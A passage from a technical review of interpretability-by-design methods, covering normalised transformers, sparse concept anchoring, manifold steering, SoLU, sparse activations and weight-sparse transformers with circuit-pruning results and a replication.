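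A model with 1 billion parameters, trained on passages of 4,000 tokens, took 20,000 steps to reach the loss that an ordinary transformer reached in 200,000. Each step took 80% longer, so the model reached that loss about 5.6 times faster. The ordinary transformer needed from about 4 times as many steps with passages of 1,000 tokens to 20 times as many with passages of 8,000.

*Training nGPT* (Loshchilov and Ginsburg, 2026) reports a smaller gain on larger and more modern models. These mixture-of-experts models combine attention with Mamba-2, another mechanism for carrying information along a text. The largest had 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token, and was trained on a trillion tokens. Its final validation loss was 1.175, compared with 1.211 for the ordinary version, whose loss it matched with about half the tokens. The overhead was about 6%.

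The improvement can't all be attributed to the sphere, because the normalised models also had a different optimiser and learning-rate schedule, among other changes. One optimiser setting alone reduced the tokens needed by 15–20% in tests on models of up to 7 billion parameters. Loshchilov and Ginsburg had limited compute and left a full breakdown for later. Still, normalisation is a rare case of imposed structure that seems to improve capability.

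Fixing vector lengths helps an analyst much less than a concept bottleneck does, because the axes can still rotate and the analyst still has to search for the features. Loshchilov and colleagues studied speed, accuracy and the properties of the weights, so their results don't show whether fixing lengths makes the features any easier to find.

Dot products between unit vectors can't exceed 1, which is too small a range for attention and for the output probabilities, so nGPT multiplies them by learned scales. Loshchilov and colleagues write that these scales seem to compensate for the information about magnitude that normalization removes. In a later model with 8 billion parameters, the average output scale kept growing over 4 trillion tokens of training. But in the original experiments, fixing most of the scales and learning a single one for the output reduced accuracy only slightly, which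 suggests that nGPT can work with fewer learned scales.

Normalisation complicates the picture of a representation as a sum of features, because adding one feature can change the reading of another. Suppose feature 1 points along (1, 0) and has a strength of 2. Rescaled to length 1, the representation is (1, 0). If feature 2 then appears at right angles with a strength of 1, the sum is (2, 1), which rescales to (0.89, 0.45). The reading of feature 1 has fallen from 1 to 0.89, although feature 1 itself has not changed. An ordinary transformer also rescales the inputs to its layers, but it does not rescale the running sum in its residual stream.

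### Giving one concept a fixed direction

*Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (Fraser and Wielopolski, 2025) combined a sphere with soft constraints that give some directions a meaning. The test case was an autoencoder that encodes a colour's red, green and blue values as a vector of length 1 in four or five dimensions, then reconstructs the colour from that vector. The researchers wanted red to lie along the first axis, v = (1, 0, 0, 0), and let training determine the positions of most other colours.

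The training loss adds several terms to the reconstruction error. One spreads representations over the sphere by penalising pairs that lie very close together:

separation = average over pairs of (zᵢ · zⱼ)¹⁰⁰

The high power makes this penalty very selective. Two vectors with a cosine of 0.99 contribute 0.37, while two with a cosine of 0.9 contribute only 0.00003. Another term applies only to examples labelled red, and attracts them to the chosen axis:

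anchor = 1 − z · v

To reserve the axis for red, the researchers add two penalties that repel examples from it. One penalises the square of the first coordinate for examples of any colour, and the other penalises any vector that leans towards the opposite end of the axis. Both apply to every example, but labelled examples are also subject to a stronger attraction.

The labels were few and unreliable. Each time pure red appeared in training, it had an 8% chance of being labelled. Orange, with half as much green as red, had a 0.8% chance. On average, 83 of 96,064 training examples (0.09%) carried the label. The task was easier than this low rate implies because there were only 512 distinct colours. Each appeared about 188 times, so pure red would have received its label about 15 times, whereas a rare concept in text might never recur in the same form.

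### Deleting red without deleting cyan

Fraser and Wielopolski tried two ways of removing red. Suppression subtracts the part of the representation that points towards red, much as researchers do when they test a probe's direction, and leaves the weights unchanged. Ablation permanently sets to zero all the weights that write to or read from the first coordinate. The table shows how much each method increased the reconstruction error, which was at most 0.001 beforehand. Replacing red with middle grey would give an error of 0.25, and replacing it with a random colour would give 0.33 on average.

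| Colour | Suppression, no repulsion | Ablation, no repulsion | Ablation, with repulsion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.284 | 0.333 | 0.343 |
| Yellow | 0.046 | 0.031 | 0.024 |
| Magenta | 0.048 | 0.034 | 0.009 |
| Green | 0.000 | 0.035 | 0.001 |
| Blue | 0.000 | 0.034 | 0.000 |
| Cyan | 0.000 | 0.341 | 0.000 |
| Grey | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.001 |

Suppression removed red and slightly damaged its neighbours, yellow and magenta. Ablation without repulsion also destroyed cyan, the opposite of red, because training had put cyan at the negative end of the same axis. Ablation removes the whole axis, while suppression acts only on the positive side and so spared cyan. The attraction term did nothing to keep cyan off the axis. The repulsion terms kept it away, so ablation with them left cyan unharmed.

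The cyan result is a warning for auditors. The researchers knew exactly where red was represented because they had put it there, but they still had to examine the trained network to find out what else was represented on that axis.

Fraser and Wielopolski trained each design with 60 random seeds, and the table shows results from the most selective of the best-balanced models. They measured selectivity by how closely the damage to a colour followed its similarity to red, with 1 as a perfect score. Suppression was consistent across seeds, at 0.95 ± 0.02. Ablation averaged 0.86 ± 0.15, and some runs fell below 0.1. The researchers could not find constant strengths for the loss terms that worked well, so they varied them during training, tuning the schedules by hand while watching the representations move.

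Deletion may also leave a trace, because an encoder that has lost its red axis produces unusually short vectors for red inputs before rescaling them. Someone with access to the model could use this to work out what its developers had removed. Fraser and Wielopolski suggest a little fine-tuning might then restore it.

They have not yet tested the method on a language model. As next steps, they plan to try a small transformer that learns sums such as "red + blue = magenta", and then models the size of GPT-2. For text, they propose labelling whole passages and weakly attracting every token in a labelled passage, in the hope that relevant tokens will appear in those passages more often than others. Steerling-8B already learns from passage labels in a similar way, though without fixed directions.

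A transformer would also be a harder test of containment. The colour decoder gets all its information about the input through four or five numbers, so a network that loses the red axis has few other ways to represent red. A transformer's residual stream has thousands of dimensions and dozens of layers where a second copy of the concept could form, as can happen with gradient routing.

### Days of the week on a loop

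Anchoring also requires a researcher to know what shape a concept should have. A single direction suits a property that is present to a greater or lesser degree, but not one like the day of the week. If a network spaces the seven days evenly and in order around a circle, Sunday and Tuesday have the same value along the direction of Monday, so that direction alone can't distinguish them.

| Day | Reading along Monday's direction |
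|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 |
| Tuesday, Sunday | 0.62 |
| Wednesday, Saturday | −0.22 |
| Thursday, Friday | −0.90 |

A circle representing the days of the week needs two dimensions, even though the day varies in only one way. Tuesday and Sunday have the same coordinate along the direction for Monday, so you can't distinguish them by that coordinate alone, and suppressing that direction would change the representations of both.

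Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues studied such shapes in Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary language model, in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026). They asked the model questions like "What is four days after Monday?", averaged the activations in a late layer over all questions with the same answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. The curves for days and months were loops, while those for letters of the alphabet and people's ages were open.

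They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. When the answer is Friday, the model gives most of the probability to Friday and a little to Thursday and Saturday, so its output distributions also form a loop in weekday order. If the curve in the activations reflects how the model uses the concept, distances along it should match distances along the output curve.

The researchers then moved the model's activation from one answer to another in 50 steps, either in a straight line, as ordinary steering does, or along the fitted curve. They scored how far the outputs along each path differed from those the model produces naturally, with lower scores for more natural outputs.

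| Concept | Match between distances, straight | Match, along the curve | Straying, straight | Straying, along the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 0.53 | 0.89 | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 0.71 | 0.999 | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 0.36 | 0.999 | 13.49 | 5.21 |

Along the curve, the model's answer moved smoothly through the days in between. Along the straight line, it tended to jump between days that aren't adjacent, and partway along, unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any of the days. This happened because two days that are three apart on a circle of radius 1 are separated by an angle of 154°, so the midpoint of the straight line between them is only 0.22 from the centre, where the model never represents any day.

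Wurgaft and colleagues also picked a natural sequence of outputs and searched for activations that would produce it, without using the fitted curve. The activations they found followed the curve much better than a straight line does for days (0.77 against 0.42, where 1 is a perfect match), months and letters. For ages the match was looser, at 0.47 against 0.24. This is good evidence that the curve affects the model's outputs and isn't just a pattern an analyst can draw through the activations.

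The results are only limited evidence against using straight directions. The straight and curved paths begin and end at the same activations, so an operator who only wants to turn Tuesday into Friday can use either. The paths differ in between, which matters when someone wants to adjust a concept by degrees. The four concepts also have a natural order that was known beforehand, and the experimenters needed examples of every value to fit the curves. It is unknown whether deception or sycophancy has a comparable shape, and a single direction has worked reasonably well for refusal.

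### Reserving a region instead of a line

Fraser and Wielopolski anticipated the problem. Besides anchoring a concept to a direction, their method can confine it to a chosen set of dimensions by penalising the coordinates outside that set:

subspace = sum of zᵢ² over all dimensions i outside the set

The researchers confined vivid colours to the first two dimensions but did not specify where each hue should go. During training, the network arranged the hues in a colour wheel. Ablating both dimensions raised the error by 0.25 to 0.33 for every vivid colour they tested but barely changed it for black, white and grey.

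This keeps part of anchoring's appeal, since an analyst knows which two dimensions to look at. But the analyst still has to discover how the concept is laid out in them. Someone also has to choose the number of dimensions. Two are enough for a circle, but nobody knows how many would be needed for deception, which Fraser and Wielopolski mention as a concept with many forms.

Curvature also complicates suppression on a sphere. Subtracting the red component leaves a vector shorter than 1. The decoder was not trained on such vectors, and its output is close to grey. This is convenient for removing red, but the same method would be useless for removing grey. Fraser and Wielopolski also tried rotating representations away from red while keeping their length at 1, which turns red into nearby colours. Wurgaft and colleagues do something similar on a larger scale in Llama, where they have to fit the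 surface because no designer specified it.

Some geometry doesn't exist until the model is in use. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid and gave a language model a long list of words from a random walk between neighbouring squares. As the model processed the list, its activations for those words came to form a curved sheet that matched the grid. The researchers could change the row without changing the column by steering the activations along the sheet. Because the prompt created this grid, no one could have reserved dimensions for it during training.

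## Training with sparse activations and sparse weights

Unlike anchoring, sparse training does not require researchers to choose concepts in advance. They limit how many neurons can be active at once, or how many connections each neuron can have, and hope that each neuron will then represent a single feature. Anthropic's researchers limited activity, and had concluded by 2023 that this could not make every neuron in a language model represent only one feature. OpenAI's researchers later limited connections and obtained some circuits small enough to draw in full, but their models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary ones.

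### Monosemantic neurons in a toy network

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, tested whether making a network's neurons monosemantic necessarily worsens its performance. They generated inputs from 512 artificial features, each present in 1 input in 64, so an input contained eight on average. A fixed random matrix compressed the 512 feature strengths into 64 numbers. The network had to recover the original strengths from those numbers using a layer of 1,024 ReLU neurons. Because the researchers had created the features, they could measure every neuron's response to each one. They scored a neuron by dividing its strongest response to any feature by the sum of its positive responses to all of them.

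In the pentagon of five features in two dimensions, a neuron that reads along the direction of feature 1 responds with 1 to that feature and 0.31 to each of its two neighbours, so its score is 1/1.62 = 0.62. An offset of −0.4 reduces these responses to 0.6 and 0, which raises the score to 1. The next layer can scale the 0.6 back up, but the neuron no longer responds to feature 1 when the feature's strength is below 0.4.

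Jermyn and colleagues found that networks trained at different learning rates reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each, and another five had two. These neurons had moderately negative offsets. When they started all the offsets near −1, the networks became highly monosemantic at every learning rate, with no increase in loss.

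Polysemantic neurons in these networks were therefore partly a result of which solution training happened to reach. But the layer had twice as many neurons as features, and nobody knows how many neurons a language model would need for the same ratio. Extra neurons also need extra compute. When Jermyn and colleagues tried to save compute by making the network sparse in a simple way, the loss rose substantially. Even the most monosemantic networks kept about 64 neurons that each responded to many features.

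### What SoLU revealed and hid

Earlier that year, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, had tried to make neurons more interpretable in full language models, the largest with about 50 billion parameters. They replaced the simple function inside each MLP with

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Softmax converts a layer's values into positive shares that add up to 1, and the largest values take most of the total. Strongly active neurons therefore suppress weaker ones, and a feature keeps its strength only if it is concentrated on a few neurons. The table compares two ways of storing a feature in a layer of eight neurons, both starting with a length of 4.

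| Feature stored on | Values before | Values after SoLU | Length after SoLU | Length after LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron | 4 on one, 0 on seven | 3.5 on one, 0 on seven | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| Four neurons | 2 on four, 0 on four | 0.44 on four, 0 on four | 0.9 | 2.8 |

SoLU alone made neurons much easier to interpret, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues fixed this by adding a LayerNorm step after SoLU, which subtracts the average and rescales the result. The models then performed like ordinary ones between 5% smaller and 5% larger. But LayerNorm also gives both vectors the same length, as the last column shows, so the feature spread over four neurons regains everything it lost. Elhage and colleagues came to believe that superposition was being "smuggled through" in small activations, which an analyst looking at the values before LayerNorm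 would probably ignore.

To measure interpretability, three of the researchers, who didn't know which model each neuron came from, spent a minute or two per neuron looking at about 20 passages that activated it strongly. They marked a neuron as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models of 1 to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to 60%. In the 64-layer model it rose only from 33% to 42%, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 60 neurons from each model.

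SoLU helped the researchers learn what neurons in different layers do. Neurons in early layers often assemble tokens into words, or distinguish the same token in different languages. For example, one neuron responded to the word "die" in German, another in Dutch and a third in Afrikaans. The researchers had made almost no progress with such neurons in ordinary models. However, Elhage and colleagues later warned that their measure covers only a neuron's strongest activations. Further experiments made them doubt that a neuron with one meaning at high activation has the same single meaning at low activation. SoLU encourages this discrepancy because it pushes other features into the weak activations, which the measure leaves out.

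### The argument against sparse architectures

Anthropic's researchers then trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, the extreme case of sparsity. Such a layer has no superposition, because it never adds two neurons' directions together. Bricken and colleagues report that individual neurons were still polysemantic, and explain why with an example.

Suppose four features, A, B, C and D, are equally common and never occur together, and each determines a different next token. The model has one neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron responds only to A, the model can predict A's token with certainty when the neuron is on, but three tokens are possible when it is off. If the neuron responds to both A and B, two tokens are possible whether it is on or off. Language models are trained on cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model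 gave to the correct token. The table also includes squared error, summed over the four tokens.

| Neuron responds to | Cross-entropy loss | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| A only | ¾ × ln 3 = 0.82 | 0.50 |
| A and B | ln 2 = 0.69 | 0.50 |

The polysemantic neuron gives a lower cross-entropy loss than the monosemantic one, but both give the same squared error. Jermyn and colleagues trained their toy models on squared error, so their results don't carry over directly to language models, which are trained on cross-entropy. The difference between the losses also helps explain why Anthropic turned to dictionary learning. Sparse autoencoders are trained to reconstruct activations with squared error, so Bricken and colleagues could expect sparsity to work in the autoencoder even though it had failed in the language model. They called the architectural approach "more fundamentally non-viable" and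 concluded that no architectural change would make language models fully monosemantic.

However, the example depends on a shortage of neurons. If there are three neurons and at most one can be active, A, B and C can each have their own, and D can be the case where all three are off. The loss is then zero, and sharing a neuron would only raise it. The argument therefore shows that sparsity doesn't produce monosemantic neurons when there are too few neurons to represent the features separately. Language surely has a great many features, so the shortage may be permanent, but the example can't show how a layer that is both sparse and very wide would behave.

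### A wide, sparse network trained on stories

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained networks of this kind on next-token prediction with cross-entropy loss. Their main model has five layers and was trained on short children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, 32 times the width of the residual stream, and a TopK step keeps only the eight largest activations for each token.

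To measure interpretability, the researchers tested 100 neurons from each network, using 20 new examples per neuron and much the same description-and-prediction method that others have used for dictionary features.

| Network | Neurons per layer | Active at once | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, same loss as the sparse network | 1,024 | No limit | 0.61 |
| Ordinary, same width as the sparse network | 8,192 | No limit | 0.67 |
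| Sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 0.87 |

Guessing would score 0.5, so width alone helped only a little. Neurons that respond to a single word can also score highly, but Korznikov and colleagues inspected 20 random neurons by hand as well and found a recognisable concept for every one, including verbs of planning, loud sounds and the moral at the end of a story.

This is good evidence against the broadest reading of the 2023 argument, since cross-entropy training did produce neurons that mostly had one meaning. But children's stories need far fewer features than general text, so 8,192 neurons per layer may have been enough to avoid a severe shortage. The sparse network also needed eight times as many neurons as the ordinary one with the same loss. Korznikov and colleagues fitted a formula to 35 networks,

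loss = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

where M is the width multiplier and K is the number of active neurons. According to this fit, cutting K from 64 to 8 requires only 2.3 times the width to keep the loss constant. They consider this trade-off affordable for larger models, but the fit covers only networks of five layers, and at the greatest width with eight active neurons, 23% of the neurons had stopped responding to anything.

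The network can also be used to test discovery methods, because its neurons are readable and its MLP output is a known sum of eight of their directions. Korznikov and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder on one layer, giving each the correct number of entries and active features. On average, a neuron's true output direction had a cosine similarity of 0.47 with the closest autoencoder direction and 0.71 with the closest transcoder direction. This suggests that predicting an MLP's output from its input identifies its parts better than reconstructing the output alone, although neither method came close to a perfect match.

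Korznikov and colleagues then trained an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer of 8,192. Each neuron in the smaller layer took 80% of its activity from about 150 of the original neurons, often with unrelated meanings. One neuron combined signals for body parts, verbs after "they" and expressions of time. They thus observed polysemantic neurons forming when a network has to imitate a wider, sparser one, as the superposition hypothesis predicts.

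### Sparsity in the residual stream

In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) made the hidden state passed between layers sparse. In a model with 2,048 dimensions, each layer except the last two keeps the 64 largest values and sets the rest to zero. They phased in this restriction over the first fifth of training. The resulting hidden state resembles the list of feature strengths in a sparse autoencoder, but the model computes with it directly, so an analyst doesn't have to worry that a separately trained dictionary has missed something.

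The same coordinate can also keep its meaning across layers. Coordinate 894 responded selectively to the word "work" in nearly every layer, and Takahashi and colleagues could trace how this developed over training. Adding a constant to it made the model write about a power plant and its engines, although the text soon became repetitive. They also found that each coordinate's activity was concentrated on fewer tokens than in an ordinary model. Part of this follows from the design, since a coordinate that is usually zero can respond to fewer tokens.

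Takahashi and colleagues' results for the larger models suggest that the constraint does materially harm performance, although they write that it does not. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better. Guessing would score about 25% on each of the two multiple-choice tests below.

| Model with 2,048 dimensions | Perplexity | ARC-Easy (science questions) | HellaSwag (continuing a text) |
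|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 8 layers | 11.22 | 58.1% | 32.8% |
| Ordinary, 24 layers | 9.33 | 64.1% | 37.5% |
| TopK, 24 layers | 11.63 | 32.6% | 27.9% |

The sparse model did worse on all three measures than an ordinary model with a third as many layers. The difference was small on some other tests, including one where both models scored close to chance.

Sparse activations don't always reduce capability, particularly when they save computation. In Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, each expert in a mixture-of-experts layer shrinks to a single neuron, and a router selects eight at a time from a very large pool. The neurons have no nonlinear function of their own. Once the router has chosen them, the layer computes

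output = g₁(a₁ · x)b₁ + … + g₈(a₈ · x)b₈

where g is a neuron's routing weight, a is the direction it reads and b is the direction it writes. The full layer adds up several such groups. With the same training compute, models of this kind with up to 4 billion parameters predicted text better than ordinary transformers.

There is less evidence that they are easier to interpret. In a four-layer model trained on children's stories, Schug compared the sets of neurons that the router chose for different words. The sets for characters' names were similar to one another and to those for pronouns. But the sets most similar to the one for "wore" belonged to words with no obvious connection to it. The comparison shows which words the model processes similarly, but doesn't establish that each neuron has a single meaning.

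### Keeping one weight in a thousand

A neuron with a clear meaning can still have thousands of connections, and an analyst has to consider all of them to explain how it gets its value. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the connection weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the weights with the largest magnitude in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 remained.

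A row of four weights, of which training may keep two, shows how the connections can change.

| Stage | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.90 | −0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| After the update | 0.85 | −0.25 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| After keeping the largest two | 0.85 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |

Training still calculates an update for every weight, including those at zero, so a useful connection can replace a weaker one. The models start dense, and the limit on nonzero weights tightens over the first half of training. The models also keep only a quarter of the activations at various points in the network. A table that predicts the next token from the current token alone stays dense, so that the sparse weights don't have to memorise common pairs.

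A neuron with only a few connections can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream. Spreading one concept over many coordinates would use up connections needed elsewhere. The choice of axes therefore matters, unlike in an ordinary transformer, where the residual stream can be rotated freely. Rotating it in a sparse model would normally turn a few large weights into many small ones.

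### Pruning to the smallest circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of Python code. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Another is to track whether a variable holds a set or a string, which determines whether ".add" or "+=" should follow its name.

For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could do it. They divided the model into nodes, which are individual neurons, attention channels, and points where a layer reads or writes one coordinate of the residual stream. The edges are the nonzero weights between nodes. A neuron that reads one coordinate and writes to another counts as three nodes and two edges.

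Every node has a switch. When the switch is off, the node's activation stays fixed at its average over the training data. The search adjusts the switches to reduce

task loss + c × (number of nodes switched on)

where the constant c sets how heavily size counts. The model's own weights don't change. A switch has no slope for training to follow, so the search uses a smooth approximation to decide which way to move each one. In most experiments, the final circuit had to reach a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct answer.

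Averaged over the tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller in a sparse model than in a dense one with the same loss on general Python code. Gao and colleagues also deleted each circuit while leaving the rest of the model in place. Performance on the task fell sharply, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

### How a sparse model closes a string

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It works in two steps:

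1. In the earliest MLP, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In layer 10, an attention head uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies the output of the other neuron to the end of the string. A positive value raises the score of a closing double mark, and a negative value raises that of a single one.

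If the opening quotation mark gets an attention score of 4 and two later tokens each get 0, softmax assigns the mark e⁴/(e⁴ + 2), or 96%, of the attention. If the type neuron outputs +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the head writes 0.96 or −0.96 at the final position, and the model can predict the right mark from the sign.

The two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the nine in the circuit. Because there are so few connections, Gao and colleagues hope researchers will eventually be able to find such circuits by following the weights, without first choosing a task. Some of the nodes kept a single meaning across all the training data, but others did not.

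They analysed two more circuits by hand, and each took about a day. They had picked all three tasks because they looked simple. In the circuit for closing nested lists, an attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens, and a later head compares the average with a threshold. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 would distinguish a nested list from a flat one. But two opening brackets among 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the circuit would misclassify the nested list as flat.

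Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and then observed it in the full, unpruned model. They also correctly predicted that unmatched brackets in an earlier comment would make the model treat a flat list as nested. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake with long lists. These predictions are stronger evidence than the circuit's size because they concern the full model's behaviour on inputs that were not used to find the circuit.

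The bracket circuit is less tidy than the one for strings. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers left out other components with another 1,217 connections. They also merged some apparently redundant parts by hand. They only partly explained how the model tracks a variable's type. In their account, one attention head copies the variable's name to the place where its type appears, and a later head uses the name to retrieve the type.

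### Size, sparsity and compute

For a model of a given size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but raises the loss on general code. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves this trade-off, reducing both the loss and the size of the circuits. The wider model has more ways to arrange the same number of connections, and each neuron has fewer of them.

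This improvement has so far been limited to small models. Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still described this as a challenge in November 2026. Some nodes in the circuits for more complex tasks were also polysemantic. The researchers suggest that their models may be too narrow, since each layer has thousands of neurons, while sparse autoencoders can have millions of entries. A little superposition may also be useful enough to persist under any practical limit.

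The larger obstacle is compute. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. A model with 1 nonzero weight in 1,000 needs very few multiplications in principle, but graphics chips are fast because they multiply large, solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, the units that do this can perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Scattered weights don't form solid blocks, so the fast units mostly multiply zeros.

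Training also takes extra computation because it calculates an update for every weight, including those that are zero, and begins with a dense model. Better software could reduce some of this inefficiency. Gao and colleagues argue that even specialised hardware could not make sparse training as efficient as dense training, because the chip would need extra space to send each weight to its own destination. They consider it infeasible to train an interpretable frontier model this way.

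OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) proposes either extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models or finding more efficient ways to train for interpretability. Gao and colleagues made a start on extraction by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned "bridges" between their activations. They also suggest building sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, a 2020 language model, to learn which kinds of circuit to look for in stronger models.

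### A replication and a nonsense task

A researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program repeated the experiment on models trained on simple English stories, and the main result largely held up. On two tasks that involved choosing a pronoun, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same task loss. On a third task, predicting whether a sentence ends in a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

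The researcher then tested whether the circuits described what the models were doing. In one test, the pruning method had to find a circuit for a nonsensical task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a clause about a man and "when" after a clause about a woman. The model had no reason to have learned this rule, yet about 30 nodes were enough to follow it more than 95% of the time. The ordinary task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes to reach a similar loss. The larger circuit for the nonsensical task is somewhat reassuring, but 30 nodes is still few, so a compact circuit isn't good evidence that a model had learned the behaviour.

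Some nodes also changed their meaning when the rest of the network was switched off. One node was positive for male names in the full model and negative for female names in the pruned one. An attention head that focused on a person's name in the full model spread its attention evenly in the pruned one. The pruned circuit still worked because the remaining channels responded strongly only to names. An analyst who studied only that circuit would have missed how the full model finds the name.

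The clearest failure involved sentences like "When Leo was at the store, Mia urged…", where the next word should match the gender of the first person. The examples used for pruning always had one male and one female name. A circuit can therefore succeed in two ways:

| Rule | Leo, then Mia | Leo, then Peter |
|---|---|---|
| Match the first name | "him" (correct) | "him" (correct) |
| Choose the opposite of the second name | "him" (correct) | "her" (wrong) |

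The full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81% when both names had the same gender, so it can't have relied on the second rule. The researcher pruned it 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 attempts reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability close to zero on same-gender sentences, as they would if they followed the second rule.

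These failures arose in pruning. The sparse model itself did not change, and it handled same-gender sentences well until the search switched off most of its nodes. The search selects for a low task loss and a small circuit, but not for whether the circuit works in the same way as the full model. With thousands of nodes to choose from, it can find a combination that gets the right answers through a different mechanism. A final normalisation step makes this easier by amplifying whatever small signal remains. Holding that step's scaling at its original values produced much larger circuits, which generalised better in one model but worse in another.

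The replication therefore weakens the evidence that sparse training simplified the models, because the 16-fold difference in circuit size also came from pruning, but it doesn't show that sparse training failed to simplify them. The comparison needs repeating with a method that checks faithfulness. The replication was also more prone to shortcuts in one respect, since it set deleted nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues fixed them at their averages. When the replication used averages instead, the circuits were usually larger, with around 100 nodes for matching a pronoun to a name, and the researcher thought they might have been more faithful. The successful predictions about long lists and stray brackets are unaffected, because Gao and colleagues tested them on the full model.

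Gao and colleagues had themselves warned that fixing nodes at their averages is an imperfect test. A stricter test, causal scrubbing, replaces each supposedly irrelevant node with values it takes on other inputs, and swaps values that supposedly mean the same thing. If the explanation is right, neither change should affect performance, but their circuits did not fully pass this test.

### Interpreting one weight at a time

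Another way to avoid the problem is to study the full model without extracting a circuit. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one MLP weight at a time and recorded the passages where the model's predictions changed. A language model then read those passages and wrote up to 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters, each as a short Python function. One rule was that the weight matters when the current token is "import" or "from".

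To test a rule, the researchers restored the weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it did not. Suppose the model's loss is 2.000 normally and 2.010 without the weight. If restoring the weight where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.001, the rule recovers 90% of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.009, the rest of the text accounts for 10%. The rule's score is the lower of 0.9 and 1 − 0.1, so it is 0.9. A weight counted as interpretable if its best rule scored at least 0.75 and applied to no more than half of the text.

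Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim applied this test to OpenAI's sparse code model, a sparse and a dense model from the replication, and the ordinary language model Pythia-70M. The table shows the percentage of sampled nonzero weights that passed. The strictest test required a reliably high average score across ten new samples of text.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | One new sample | Ten new samples |
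|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70M | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models give the fairest comparison, since they share an architecture and training data. On the strictest test, the sparse model's share of interpretable weights was about six times the dense model's. Part of this gap arises because a single weight in a dense model usually has a very small effect, which random variation between samples can hide. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with large effects passed the test.

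Most nonzero weights remained unexplained even in the sparse models. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say that the great majority of parameters have explanations, but they count the weights that training set to zero. Those weights are easy to explain because they do nothing. An analyst can ignore them, but they don't help explain what the remaining weights do.

Individual weights can still add detail to a neuron's label. One neuron in the code model responded mainly to numbers. Its nine incoming weights had separate rules, some for single digits and others for numbers of two or three digits.

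A rule identifies when a weight matters but not what the weight computes. Nearly all the rules that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found depend on the current token or its immediate neighbours. None tracks a condition over a longer stretch of text, such as being inside an open string, although the string-closing circuit as a whole does.

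## Combining imposed structure with later analysis

Weight-sparse models are easier to trace than ordinary ones, but the models people use are dense. Several groups have therefore tried to bring imposed structure to existing models. Some train a more readable model to pair with the existing one, and others lightly retrain the existing model until its circuits shrink. Findings from analysis could also guide how a model is trained, but this is disputed because training a model to produce the desired readings on an interpretability tool may make those readings unreliable.

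### A sparse partner for a dense model

Gao and colleagues train a weight-sparse model to match the computation of an already trained dense model, layer by layer. Before every attention block and every MLP, a "bridge" translates between the two models' activations. Its encoder converts dense activations into sparse ones by applying a linear map and keeping only the largest values. Its decoder, a second linear map, converts sparse activations back into dense ones. Each bridge is in effect a sparse autoencoder whose dictionary entries are the coordinates of a working model.

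The sparse model still learns to predict text, and three further terms tie it to the dense one:

1. The translation error is the squared difference between translated and real activations, scaled by their size and taken in both directions.
2. The dense-to-sparse term runs the dense model up to some layer, translates its activations and lets the sparse model finish. The penalty is the KL divergence between the dense model's own predictions and those of the hybrid.
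3. The sparse-to-dense term does the same with the roles reversed.

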